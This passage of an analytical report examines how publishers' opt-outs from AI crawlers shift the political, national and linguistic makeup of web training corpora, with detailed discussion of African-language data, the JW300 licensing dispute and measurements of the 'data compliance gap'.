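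Refusals alone could produce a rise of this size. If balanced sites supplied the other 72.3% in 2020, and the refusal rates were 18.5% for balanced sites and about 7% for hyperpartisan ones, the formula gives an increase in the hyperpartisan share to 30.4%. The timing also fits, since balanced and partisan sites blocked CCBot at nearly the same rate (2.6% and 3.0%) in September 2022, before the wave of AI opt-outs.

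The match could still be a coincidence. The calculation uses rates per site and applies the GPTBot rates to CCBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report only that the results for CCBot were similar. Partisan sites may also have published more, other sites may have closed, or Common Crawl may have visited different pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti present the increase "without inferring causation".

Their other growth figures are hard to reconcile with the change from 27.7% to 31.0%, a relative increase of about 12%. Using Media Bias/Fact Check ratings for the same years, they report increases of 29% for hyperpartisan right content and 19% for hyperpartisan left content. In their discussion, they compare the periods before and after 2023 and report increases of 43.5% for the right and 54.6% for the left, and an 11.3% fall for balanced sites. The different periods and scales may explain part of the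 discrepancy. But at the refusal rates they measured, partisan sites would gain at most about 10% under the formula, so refusals can't account for most of a 54.6% increase.

The figure for reliable news has a similar problem. Outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26% of FineWeb's tokens, while hyperpartisan right content supposedly rose from 19.3% to 24.8%. Taken literally, these figures mean that FineWeb in 2020 had about forty times as much hyperpartisan right text as text from highly factual outlets. The two percentages probably have different denominators. Reliable news fell, as expected from the refusal rates, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

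Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared five million sentences from each political group in a 2025 FineWeb snapshot to see which subjects partisan sites would add. Left-wing sites paired words such as "climate" and "change" or "union" and "workers" unusually often, and right-wing sites did the same with "pro" and "life" or "faith" and "God". More partisan text would therefore change a corpus's subjects as well as its political slant, though only experiments on trained models can show whether the opinions in their output change too.

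The educational quality of newer FineWeb snapshots did not fall, even though more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens that Common Crawl had collected before 2024 came from sites that now bar its crawler from those pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti graded 10,000 passages from each FineWeb release with the classifier that FineWeb's makers had used to select educational text. The share of tokens good enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. Other educational pages evidently made up for the blocked ones. The classifier rates how useful a text would be for teaching, so its scores are weak evidence about political balance or the supply of original reporting.

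### Why developers end up with different mixes

Refusals can leave developers with different corpora, because site owners bar some crawlers but not others. Longpre and colleagues found that in April 2024, restrictions on OpenAI's crawlers covered 25.9% of tokens from the largest C4 domains. The figure was 13.3% for both Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. These gaps favoured developers whose crawlers were less well known.

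Some publishers now bar every crawler they have not approved. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that Dow Jones switched to this approach in May 2026. The *Journal*'s list of approved bots has more than 60 entries, including search engines and three crawlers from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. The policy bars a start-up's crawler even if nobody at the newspaper has heard of it. Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers bar all bots by default, but they include Reuters and several of News Corp's British and Australian newspapers.

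A developer that pays for licences can undo part of the shift in its own corpus. In the invented corpus, suppose one developer signs training deals with publishers that hold half of the refused reliable news. Its refusal rate for reliable news falls from 55% to 27.5%, and reliable news makes up 8.0% of its corpus instead of 5.1%. A rival without deals stays at 5.1%. A publisher that admits a company's crawlers hasn't necessarily licensed its work for training, though, because many deals cover only display.

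By IPTC's count, 41.3% of news publishers' sites now block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, more than block any other AI-related crawler. About 38% block OpenAI's GPTBot. Developers that depend on Common Crawl and can't afford licences, such as university groups, may therefore end up with fewer recent news articles than OpenAI, even though publishers' complaints are mostly about large companies.

Chatbot search shows a similar divergence between companies. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, tracked which of 8,082 news and media sites blocked AI companies' crawlers for search and page lookup. They excluded training crawlers and weighted each site by its 2022 search traffic, much as the share formula weights sources by tokens. As sites blocked these crawlers, the pool of sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less factual and more right-leaning. Gemini's pool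 barely changed on either measure, and Claude's and Grok's stayed fairly stable because fewer sites had blocked them.

How the companies used the remaining sites mattered more for factual quality than the refusals did. In 2025, all five chatbots sent users to sources with better factual ratings, on average, than ordinary search engines did. Zhou and colleagues measured website visits, so the result doesn't apply directly to training, but a developer could offset refusals in much the same way by carefully choosing or weighting its permitted sources.

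## How refusals differ by country and language

Most of the surveys of genre and political leaning cover English-language sites, so they can't show whether publishers in São Paulo, Durban or Warsaw refuse AI crawlers as often as those in New York. If American publishers refuse more often than others, opt-outs should lower the American share of a corpus. They should also lower the English share if publishers in other languages refuse less often.

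### The most popular news sites

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, checked the archived robots.txt files of the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. At the end of 2023, 48% of these sites barred OpenAI's crawlers and 24% barred Google's AI crawler. The share barring OpenAI ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland, while the share barring Google ranged from 60% in Germany to 7% in Poland and Spain.

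With so few sites per country, one newspaper can change the national rate by almost seven percentage points. The 20% in Mexico and Poland is three of 15 sites in each country. The 79% in the United States is 11 of only 14 sites, because the December data lacked the *Washington Post*. Some blocks also had nothing to do with AI. The leading sites in Mexico and Poland that blocked Google's AI crawler had long barred all crawlers, and no leading site in either country seems to have reacted when Google introduced it.

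Countries also differ in the kinds of outlet their people read, but not enough to explain the gaps in blocking rates. Across the ten countries, 57% of newspaper and magazine sites blocked OpenAI, compared with 48% of broadcasters and 31% of outlets that began online. At those rates, a country with ten print titles and five online ones would have a blocking rate of 48%, and a country with the opposite mix would have 40%. The American rate is higher than the average for any type of outlet, so American publishers must have been more likely to block OpenAI than similar publishers elsewhere.

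The Reuters Institute found that sites in the Global North were generally more likely to block AI crawlers, but rates also differ between rich countries. *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* (2025), a study by the marketing software company BuzzStream, covers leading American and British news sites. According to Search Engine Journal, 58% of the American sites in the study blocked Google-Extended, compared with 29% of the British sites.

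The Reuters Institute's lists reflect what people in a country read rather than what its publishers produce, so some include foreign outlets or aggregators such as Yahoo! News. The Indian list covers only the sources that English speakers use, so India's refusal rate can't show whether newspapers in Hindi or Tamil refuse.

### All news sites in Brazil and South Africa

Two reports in a series called *The Protocol Gap* look beyond the most popular sites. In November 2025, 75% of Brazilian news websites had a robots.txt file, but only 7.2% used it to bar at least one AI crawler, according to the main findings quoted in Commbox's *The Protocol Gap*. Those sites focused on well-known crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Common Crawl and Google.

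The South African report, which Davis summarises, covers 263 news sites. Of these, 74.1% had a robots.txt file and 30.4% (80 sites) blocked at least one AI crawler in May 2026. The share blocking a crawler had been 29.7% in December 2025.

Sites in South Africa and Brazil are about equally likely to have a robots.txt file, but among sites with one, about 41% in South Africa bar an AI crawler, compared with about 10% in Brazil.

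Most of the South African refusals come from large publishers. Small, community, vernacular and independent outlets make up the majority of the 263 sites, and almost all of them do not block AI scrapers, according to Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate*. Refusals therefore probably remove more of the country's English-language journalism than of its journalism in isiZulu or Sesotho.

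### Why the national rates are hard to compare

Daily Maverick compares South Africa's 30.4% with the Reuters Institute's data and concludes that South African sites block at barely half the rate of leading publishers in the Global North. But the surveys cover different sites, date from different times and define blocking differently.

| Survey | Date | Sites | What counts as blocking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
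| Reuters Institute | End of 2023 | 15 most used in each of ten countries | Barring an OpenAI crawler or all crawlers | 48% |
| Commbox, on Brazil | November 2025 | News sites in general | Barring at least one AI crawler | 7.2% |
| Davis, on South Africa | May 2026 | 263 news sites, mostly small | Barring at least one AI crawler | 30.4% |

The choice of sites to survey can matter more than any real difference between countries. Suppose a country has 265 news sites. Nine of the 15 most popular block AI crawlers, and so do 25 of the other 250. The blocking rate would be 60% in a survey of the top 15 and 13% in a survey of all 265. South Africa's 80 blocking sites could include all of its 15 most popular news sites or none of them, so we can't tell from the national rate how South Africa would have ranked among the Reuters Institute's ten countries.

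Brazil and South Africa are easier to compare with each other because the two *Protocol Gap* reports use the same measure, and South Africa's earlier count came only a month after Brazil's. In those counts, the rate was 29.7% in Brazil and 7.2% in South Africa. Part of the gap could still come from how the researchers compiled their lists of sites, since a list with more tiny local outlets would probably produce a lower rate.

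### Other African countries

Surveys that include more African countries provide little information about African publishers. Zyte examined 1,111 websites that are popular in Nigeria and found that 14.4% named at least one AI crawler in a Disallow rule. It found the same rate for South Africa, which is less surprising given that Zyte counts a site in every country where it is popular, wherever its owner is based. Its 22,138 sites produce 216,327 country records, so the average site counts towards about ten countries. The Nigerian sample therefore includes foreign sites, and most of the sites in it aren't news sites.

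IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly survey, covers news publishers in 122 countries, but IPTC's *All sites* includes only a few outlets from each African country, such as four from Cameroon and three from Malawi. One Malawian editor's decision could change the national refusal rate by 33 percentage points. These sources can't provide a reliable refusal rate for news sites in Nigeria, Kenya or Ethiopia, let alone for sites in Hausa, Swahili or Amharic.

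### Token losses by language

A country's refusal rate can't be converted directly into a rate for a language, because publishers in Lagos, Delhi and Johannesburg all produce English text. The developers of Apertus, the open Swiss model, measured how much text each language lost when they removed text from sites that had opted out.

In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ranked web domains by how much text each had contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb2, then selected the top million English and top million non-English domains. For each domain that still responded, they retrieved the robots.txt file as of January 2025. If the file barred any of 11 AI crawlers, or all crawlers, they deleted the site's text from every snapshot since 2013. If they could not obtain a file, they kept the text.

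| Data | Tokens before | Tokens after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (FineWeb-Edu) | 4.9 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 8% |
| Other languages (FineWeb2) | 47 trillion | 45 trillion | 4% |

By these figures, the data had 9.6 tokens in other languages for each English token before the filtering and 10 afterwards, a rise of about 4%. Hernández-Cano and colleagues add that the losses outside English were mainly in large European languages. The higher ratio supports the idea that refusals make a corpus less English, but the change is small. The filtering also adds no text in any other language, so Yoruba, for example, would make up a slightly larger part of the corpus without gaining any sentences.

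The two datasets aren't quite comparable, because FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that a classifier rated as educational, while FineWeb2 covers every kind of page. Some of the difference in losses could come from genre instead of language. The English loss may also have grown since January 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti later traced more than 20% of FineWeb-Edu's pre-2024 tokens to sites that barred Common Crawl's crawler. If English lost 20% and other languages still lost 4%, the ratio would rise by 20%, but refusals in other languages have probably increased too.

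### Checking the 47 trillion tokens

The multilingual total of 47 trillion tokens looks far too high. Hernández-Cano and colleagues count 4.57 billion documents in FineWeb2, so that total would mean an average of more than 10,000 tokens per document, compared with about 430 in C4.

Their training recipe suggests that the whole dataset has about 10.7 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of the reported 45 trillion. The first stage of training used the best third of the text in 20 large languages and a random third in the others, which came to 3.56 trillion tokens. The English figure is more consistent with the recipe, which lists 4.8 trillion tokens for FineWeb-Edu.

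If the same counting error inflated the totals before and after filtering, the 4% loss and the 4% rise in the ratio are still correct. But the corpus would have two to three tokens in other languages for each English token, not ten.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also list the documents they removed, and these counts don't match the token losses either. The list contains 477,587 documents in languages other than English, about 0.01% of FineWeb2. A 4% token loss would normally mean removing well over a hundred million documents, so the list may cover only a sample.

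### What the Apertus figures can miss

A 4% loss across all languages other than English is almost no guide to losses in the small ones. The 40 largest languages in FineWeb2 account for 97.6% of its documents, and none of those languages comes from sub-Saharan Africa. More than 1,800 other pairs of language and script make up the remaining 2.4%. If refusals removed half the documents in each of those pairs, FineWeb2 would shrink by only 1.2%.

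The developers may also have missed refusals by small sites, because they checked only the top million non-English domains. A domain is certain to make that list only if it holds more than a millionth of all the text, or about 4,600 documents of average length. The newspaper in Kano, with its 20,000 articles, would probably make the list if Common Crawl had collected most of them, but a site with a few hundred pages might not. Missing such a site would make little difference in German, but it could matter in a smaller language, because about nine tenths of the language and script pairs in FineWeb2 have fewer than 10,000 documents in total.

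Treating missing robots.txt files as permission could hide more refusals. A newspaper that has closed can't update its file, so its text stays in the corpus even if its owners would have objected. If sites in small languages disappear more often, the measured refusal rate for those languages will be lower than it would be if all their publishers could still respond. The check also didn't cover terms of service or network-level blocks, so it understates refusals in large languages too.

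### When one site supplies much of a language's text

The effect of an opt-out depends on how much of a language's text comes from the site that opts out. Suppose a widely published language has 1,000 sites that each supply 0.1% of its text, while another language has one newspaper that supplies 40% and 600 small sites that supply 0.1% each. The first language loses 0.1% of its text when any one site opts out, but the second loses 40% if the newspaper does.

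Average refusal rates don't show this risk. If every site has a 5% chance of opting out, whatever the others do, both languages lose 5% of their text on average. The widely published language will almost certainly lose about 5%. The concentrated language will most likely lose about 3%, but it has a one-in-twenty chance of losing about 43%. Among 100 concentrated languages, about five would lose more than 40% of their text, even though the average loss would still be 5%.

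Such a loss would be too small to notice in the total for a multilingual corpus. If the concentrated language had 10,000 documents, losing 4,000 of them would shrink FineWeb2 by less than 0.0001%. A developer would have to report losses by language to reveal it.

Many small languages depend on a few sources, mostly Wikipedia and sites connected with the Bible. A religious publisher can refuse, as the Jehovah's Witnesses did when Masakhane asked for permission. When an English newspaper opts out, copies of its articles on other sites often reduce the effect. A newspaper in a small language probably has fewer copies elsewhere, so an opt-out would remove more of its text.

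### Willing to be included, or unable to refuse

A low refusal rate may mean that publishers are willing to have their text in training data. The Reuters Institute notes that some want their journalism to appear when people use AI for news. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent analysis of large publishers practices and policies* found that 60 of 70 large publishers restrict at least one AI crawler specifically. Those that leave their sites open tend to depend on reaching a wide audience. A small Brazilian site funded by advertising could reasonably make the same choice, especially since Zhao and Berman linked blocking to lost visits at large publishers.

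So far, though, South African publishers have received few readers in return for access. Davis cites Competition Commission figures showing that popular chatbots sent almost two million visits to 222 of the country's news sites in the first five months of 2025. That averages about 1,800 visits per site per month.

The low rate may instead mean that publishers lack the means to refuse. The South African report attributes it partly to differences in technical skill and resources. Like many of the artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, some site owners may not know they can refuse, even if their website software created a robots.txt file for them. The Brazilian report concludes that many sites don't use robots.txt to express any preference about AI.

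The South African report also points to publishers' dependence on Google. To keep articles out of Google's AI summaries, a publisher may have to remove them from ordinary search results, which few small outlets can risk. This is a good reason to allow Googlebot, but it doesn't explain why so many sites leave GPTBot and CCBot unblocked, since Google runs neither. An editor who isn't sure which crawler does what could still avoid blocking them for fear of disappearing from search.

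Some small outlets do refuse training when they have a simple way to do it. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* lists 21 publishers, out of 502, that use Cloudflare's signals, and all 21 refuse training. Seventeen have the same two settings, which allow search and forbid training. Fourteen of those 17 are outside Europe and North America, including *New Telegraph* in Nigeria and Tchadinfos in Chad. The identical settings suggest a template. If it is Cloudflare's ready-made file, which owners must switch on, someone at each outlet probably chose to refuse. If a host added the lines, as Shoptet did in central Europe, they are weak evidence of what the publishers want.

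Publishers' reasons for staying open affect how long their text will remain available, though not what today's corpora contain. Willing publishers will probably stay open, but a single software update could opt out many publishers who have never made a choice. In a language where a few publishers produce much of the text, a new default at the main newspaper's web host could withdraw 40% of it without the newspaper deciding anything.

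South Africa's media inquiry required AI companies to teach publishers how to use opt-outs, which may help show whether small outlets leave their sites open because they do not know how to block crawlers or because they are willing to be crawled. If small outlets start blocking crawlers after the training, many of them probably did not know how before. If they learn how and still leave their sites open, willingness becomes a more likely explanation, though some may have no time to maintain a list of crawlers.

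## What African-language corpora are made of

One opt-out can remove much of a language's text only if that text comes from a few places, as it does for most African languages. People in Africa speak more than 2,000 languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that these languages together account for less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, while Russian accounts for 13.3%.

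### How much text there is

In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens available in FineWeb2, WURA and MADLAD-400 before adapting existing models to African languages. WURA is a 2023 corpus built for African languages, and MADLAD-400 is a 2023 web corpus from Google that covers about 400 languages. The table gives counts for six African languages and English, in millions of tokens. Speaker numbers are rough estimates that include second-language speakers.

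| Language | FineWeb2 | WURA | MADLAD-400 | Speakers (millions) | Tokens per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1,051 | 1,087 | 778 | 90 | 12 |
| Amharic | 404 | 277 | 308 | 60 | 7 |
| isiZulu | 159 | 98 | 93 | 28 | 6 |
| Hausa | – | 288 | 212 | 90 | 3 |
| Yoruba | 90 | 68 | 99 | 50 | 2 |
| Wolof | 17 | – | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| English | 15,000,000 (FineWeb) | – | – | 1,500 | 10,000 |

The last column uses the FineWeb2 count, except for Hausa, where it uses the WURA count. FineWeb2 probably does contain Hausa text despite the gap in the table, because Azime and colleagues include Hausa when they compare languages by their FineWeb2 text. Adding up a row would overstate the amount of distinct text, because all three corpora draw heavily on Common Crawl and the same page can appear in each.

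The English figure comes from a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but word counts show a similar imbalance. *Language Data Visualization*, a chart by the AI research group EleutherAI, puts FineWeb at about 11.5 trillion English words. Penedo and colleagues count 570 million words of Swahili in FineWeb2 and 240 million of Amharic. That is about 20,000 English words for each Swahili word and 48,000 for each Amharic one.

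The number of people who speak a language doesn't reliably predict how much text is available in it. FineWeb2 has 1.7 billion words of Icelandic, three times its Swahili total, though fewer than half a million people speak Icelandic. Chokwe, a language of Angola and its neighbours, has over a million speakers, but Yu and colleagues found only 33,366 tokens of it, less text than most novels contain.

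*The African Languages Lab* (Wang, Ajibola and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 19 billion tokens in 40 African languages, including 2.36 billion in Yoruba, which is 26 times the FineWeb2 figure, and only 0.70 billion in Swahili. Part of the difference from FineWeb2 may come from the corpus's sources, which include several large sets of sentence pairs that software matched across the web. Some tokenizers also break Yoruba's accented letters and Amharic's script into many small pieces, which raises the count without adding text.

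These totals are small enough for one archive to matter. If the Kano newspaper's 20,000 articles average 400 tokens, they contain 8 million tokens, equal to about 3% of the Hausa in WURA. A Wolof archive of the same size would equal nearly half of the Wolof in FineWeb2.

### Where the text comes from

Scripture is the most widespread source. Missionaries translated the Bible into many African languages, and its numbered verses let a program match each sentence with its translation. "The Bible is a great source of aligned text," Kathleen Siminyu of Masakhane said at a conference, according to Teresa Hackett's report for EIFL. One translation supplies 8,000 to 30,000 verses, depending on the language, according to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025).

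Penedo and colleagues examined the small corpora in FineWeb2 that rely on Bible sites and Wikipedia, and found that they rely mostly on the Bible. The language detector is part of the cause. For many languages, the Bible was the only clean text available to train it, so it may recognise scripture more reliably than a football report full of slang and borrowed words. A corpus can therefore contain a larger share of scripture than the web pages it was drawn from.

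Wikipedia contributes less. Azime and colleagues counted 53 African languages among its 341 active editions in June 2025, and together these had less than 5% of the articles. Some small editions also contain long passages in English, which Penedo and colleagues noticed when English words turned up in their lists of the most common words in other languages.

News is usually cleaner than general web text, but only a few African languages have much of it. Foreign public broadcasters supply much of the news in several of these languages. The BBC, for example, has services in Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Swahili, but not in isiZulu or Wolof. These services share the address bbc.com with the English service, and a robots.txt file applies to a whole address. A rule written in London to protect English journalism can therefore also withdraw Hausa and Yoruba news, unless it exempts them.

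Crawlers also collect machine-translated pages, such as product descriptions that a company publishes in dozens of languages. A language detector identifies only a page's language, so these pages enter the corpus as ordinary Swahili or Yoruba. Some developers add machine translations deliberately. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate English web pages and mathematics problems into 17 African languages, producing 324 million tokens in all. For Tigrinya, they added 76 million translated tokens to 142 million from the three corpora.

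### Mislabelled and low-quality text

Language labels can be wrong even for a fairly large language. When Penedo and colleagues tried different confidence cut-offs for Swahili, they got the best model by discarding almost 65% of the pages the language detector had labelled as Swahili. Some of those pages were probably real Swahili, but the harm from the rest evidently outweighed their benefit.

In about a third of the roughly 1,900 languages checked for FineWeb2, more than 10% of documents contained none of the distinctive words listed for that language. Filtering those corpora did not remove all the errors. The finished dataset has 506 million words labeled Middle High German, more than twice its Amharic total. Nobody has spoken Middle High German since about 1500, so most of this text must be something else.

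Filtering by word list can also remove real text. Azime and colleagues cite an estimate that Nigerian Pidgin is the most widely spoken language in Africa. It shares much of its vocabulary with English, so it has few distinctive words for a filter to match. Penedo and colleagues found their word lists too strict for English-based pidgins and recovered some pages using their web addresses.

Better tools may help, though language models have also had trouble identifying African languages. In test results that Azime and colleagues reproduce, a 2024 version of GPT-4o identified the language correctly 80% of the time for African languages and 98% for those of western, northern and southern Europe.

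Correctly labelled text can still be unsuitable. In Yoruba, "ọkọ" means husband, "ọkọ́" a hoe and "ọkọ̀" a vehicle, but many people leave out the tone marks when they type. *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (2021) used only Yoruba text with proper marks, which would exclude much of what a crawler finds. *DCAD-2000* cites a finding that better cleaning could remove another 31% of MADLAD-400, although that figure isn't specific to African languages.

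### The society a reader would find

Someone who knew the Bemba speakers of Zambia only from a Bemba Bible would know a good deal about shepherds, kings and temple sacrifices, but nothing about copper mines or mobile money. Many Bemba speakers do read the Bible, so a corpus without it would misrepresent them too. The distortion arises because there is so little other text in Bemba.

The Jehovah's Witnesses' magazines cover more of modern life. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025), a study of Guinea-Bissau Creole, lists finance, transport, relationships and technology among their subjects. But they present these subjects from one denomination's point of view. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, and one article says bloodless surgery "is now more common than ever". The article is in a partial copy of the text on Hugging Face, a site for sharing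 datasets and models. An English corpus has many other articles about transfusion, but a corpus in a small language might have only this one.

A reader of an African-language corpus would find news from foreign broadcasters about elections, wars and football, though editors abroad decide which events to cover. Machine-translated web pages would add recipes and travel advice written for English speakers. The reader would find few family quarrels, local jokes or complaints about the council, because people mostly say these things aloud or write them in private messages.

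This description is most accurate for the smallest corpora. FineWeb2 contains 1.2 million Swahili documents, far more than religious publishers and Wikipedia are likely to have supplied.

### The JW300 case

JW300 is the Jehovah's Witnesses collection that Masakhane had to give up. This parallel corpus matches sentences with their translations in other languages. In *JW300*, Agić and Vulić describe crawling jw.org, the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, and taking most of the text from two magazines, *Watchtower* and *Awake!*. They released the corpus in 2019 with 109 million sentences in 343 languages, more than 100 of them African. Their poster gives the licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish", after a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial sharing. Many users missed the warning in "ish". For example, *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021) describes the corpus as "freely available for all non-commercial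 use".

Masakhane's researchers had good reasons to use JW300. *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2022) notes that two earlier groups had verified its quality for African languages, and *MMTAfrica* (2022), a translation project that drew on Masakhane's advice, used it as its first source of parallel text. For many languages, little else of that size existed. The 2021 Yoruba study took 459,871 sentence pairs from JW300 and 30,760 from the Bible, so JW300 supplied 94% of its religious sentence pairs. English and German, by contrast, had 2.1 million pairs in JW300 and over 100 million in OPUS, a free collection of translated texts.

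In 2023 a Nairobi research centre, the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT), audited Masakhane's use of JW300. According to the legal case study *Masakhane*, CIPIT found that the copyright notice on jw.org explicitly prohibited text and data mining. Masakhane asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission and stopped using the corpus when they refused. This halted translation projects and prevented members from sharing models they had already trained on it. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) gives the same sequence of legal advice, request and refusal, and adds that other research had cited JW300 more than 180 times by March 2024.

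The case study is less reliable about the corpus itself. It describes JW300 as mostly Bible translations in over 300 African languages, but Agić and Vulić list mainly magazine articles, in 343 languages from around the world. The type of text matters legally because a Bible translation may be old enough to be out of copyright, while recent magazine articles are not.

European law might have protected some of Masakhane's members, because the EU's text and data mining exception for research organisations overrides a website's terms. But Masakhane is a loose network with contributors in many countries, most of which have no such rule. Contributors therefore face different legal risks, which makes it hard to build a shared model.

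OPUS, which had distributed JW300, promises to take down any file whose legality is in doubt. It removed the corpus after a legal audit confirmed the breach of the website's terms, according to *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026). Masakhane turned to data that communities create themselves, such as Kencorpus, a collection for Kenyan languages. Contributors to such projects can cover everyday subjects and agree to the terms in advance, but someone has to write or record the material first, whereas JW300 used decades of translation that a religious organisation had already paid for.

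The refusal did not remove the Jehovah's Witnesses' text from AI training. Penedo and colleagues list jw.org among the Bible-related sites that commonly supply text to the small corpora in FineWeb2. The sentences in those pages aren't matched across languages, so they are less useful for translation, but a developer can train a language model on them and could match them again. Masakhane lost the data after asking for permission, but anyone can download some of the same text in FineWeb2 without asking.

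### Who can give permission

When a language has few sources, the copyright owner whose refusal matters most may be an organisation on another continent. The study of Guinea-Bissau Creole lists the Jehovah's Witnesses' publishing society in Pennsylvania and the Bible society of Portugal among the copyright holders of its religious texts. Speakers of the language may have no say in what these owners decide.

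Religious publishers often want people to share their texts, but not to change them. According to the description of one Bible collection on Hugging Face, most of its translations are open or carry licences that permit distribution, such as a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and adaptations. Its compilers add that they lack the resources to check each licence. Van Gassen, who audited the licences of more than twenty families of African-language corpora, argues that the ban on adaptations rules out splitting the text into tokens or adding grammatical labels.

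Even permissive licences can conflict. One common Creative Commons licence requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to release it on the same terms, which allow commercial use. Another forbids commercial use. A researcher can't publish a single dataset that combines text under both licences, because no licence would satisfy both conditions. With English text, the researcher could leave out the text under one licence, but in a language with little available text, that might be half the data.

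Licence labels can also be wrong. Van Gassen found that the licence claimed for WAXAL, a collection of African speech data, contradicts the collection's description page. Tanzil, a set of Quran translations in 42 languages, has a permissive label despite a ban on adaptations. Its OPUS page also limits it to non-commercial use.

Oral material is harder still, because one recording can involve several kinds of rights. Suppose a radio station records an elder telling a traditional story. The station may own the recording, the elder may have rights as a performer, and whoever writes the story down may have copyright in a translation or commentary. The story itself usually has no known author. In some countries it belongs to nobody, but Ghana's Copyright Act of 2005 gives the rights in folklore to the President, who holds them on behalf of the people. A research group could get permission from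 the station and still lack the consent of the elder, the state or the community that tells the story.

Many of these people are impossible to find. Older recordings often name the programme but not the speaker, and a station may have closed or changed hands. Van Gassen found that 402 of the 405 web addresses used to compile the Congolese Radio Corpus no longer worked. Later users can't check what terms applied to those pages and may have nobody to ask. An owner who can't be found can neither opt out nor give permission, so a cautious university leaves the material alone, while a developer in a country with a broad mining exception can use any copy it finds.

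### Permission or missing text

For any language, one can ask how much text a corpus would gain if every owner gave permission tomorrow.

Copyright opt-outs and data licensing would change almost nothing for Diola speakers in southern Senegal, because the lack of written Diola matters much more than copyright. Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*, report that people rarely write Diola and that its media presence is mostly on local radio. A developer building a Diola corpus would first need recordings and people to transcribe them.

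Wolof would gain a little more. Over 80% of people in Senegal speak it, but for generations schools taught only in French. Few people learned the official spelling, so spelling on social media varies widely, and many posts mix in French. Other Wolof speakers write in Ajami, an Arabic-based script learned in Quranic schools. Some of that writing is in undigitised manuscripts. The broadest collection of paired Latin and Ajami text that Mbaye and colleagues found had fewer than 70 rows for any Senegalese language. Permission to use radio archives would help only after someone transcribed them. The shortage of written text may ease, since nearly two thirds of Senegal's primary schools now use a bilingual programme in French and a national language.

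Wang and colleagues gathered 1,728 hours of speech in Luganda, a Ugandan language. That is more than for all but two of their other languages, but they placed Luganda in their lowest tier for text. With so much speech already recorded, permission to use it and transcription both matter.

Permission matters most for languages with a lot of published writing, such as Swahili, Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. With permission to use JW300 alone, Yoruba translation researchers would regain hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs. Newspapers and book publishers could supply much more text than the open web does. Opt-outs are probably a smaller obstacle for isiZulu now, since small vernacular news sites in South Africa rarely block AI crawlers. Licences would add more if they covered printed books and newspapers, though someone would still have to scan them.

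If a language's corpus is almost all scripture, permission to use the Bible translation would secure what may be most of the text that exists, but it wouldn't add text about anything else. A refusal could leave almost no text in that language to train on.

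## What missing text does to knowledge and skill

A corpus can lose text without the model losing any ability that a test would detect. To measure the loss, researchers can train two models that differ only in whether their data includes text from sites that have opted out, and then give both models the same tests. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, call the difference in scores the data compliance gap:

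```
data compliance gap = score with all the text − score without opted-out text
```

A positive gap means obeying the opt-outs made the model worse. The gap for a single corpus can vary with the test, the size of the model and the length of training. For example, a model might lose nothing on a general science test but several points on a medical one.

### Two ways to measure the gap

The exact way to measure the effect of missing text is to train two models from scratch, one with the text and one without it. Fan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Apertus, did this with FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of the English FineWeb corpus. Their robots.txt filter, the same kind the Apertus developers used, removed 8% of the tokens.

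Training every model twice is expensive, so the researchers also used a cheaper approximation that repeats only the last stage of training. They took a model trained only on permitted text and continued its training in several versions. One version received more permitted text, while the others received the same text with some opted-out documents mixed in. This method is less exact because the opted-out text appears only at the end of training, but a developer who signs a licensing deal after most of the training is done would be in much the same position.

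### General knowledge

Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and ran ten standard English tests, mostly of school science, common sense and reading. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the model trained without opted-out text averaged 42.8%. They then also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut the remaining tokens by about 4%, and the model trained without either averaged 42.6%.

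The model trained without opted-out text leads the model trained on all the text by 0.3 points overall, which is noise. The lead depends on Winogrande, a test where a model must choose which of two nouns fits a sentence. The model without opted-out text scored 57.5% on it and the model with all the text scored 52.2%, while guessing would give 50%. Removing newspapers and medical sites is unlikely to make a model better at this task, so luck probably explains most of the gap in these scores. Without Winogrande, the model with all the text would lead by 0.3 points.

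Some of the tests were also too hard for such small models. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, and all three models got about a fifth of the questions right, as they would by guessing. If a model fails a test even when trained on all the text, the test can't show what the model loses when some text is removed. On the tests where the models did much better than chance, their scores were close. This rules out a large loss of general English knowledge at this scale, but not a small one.

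### Where gaps appeared

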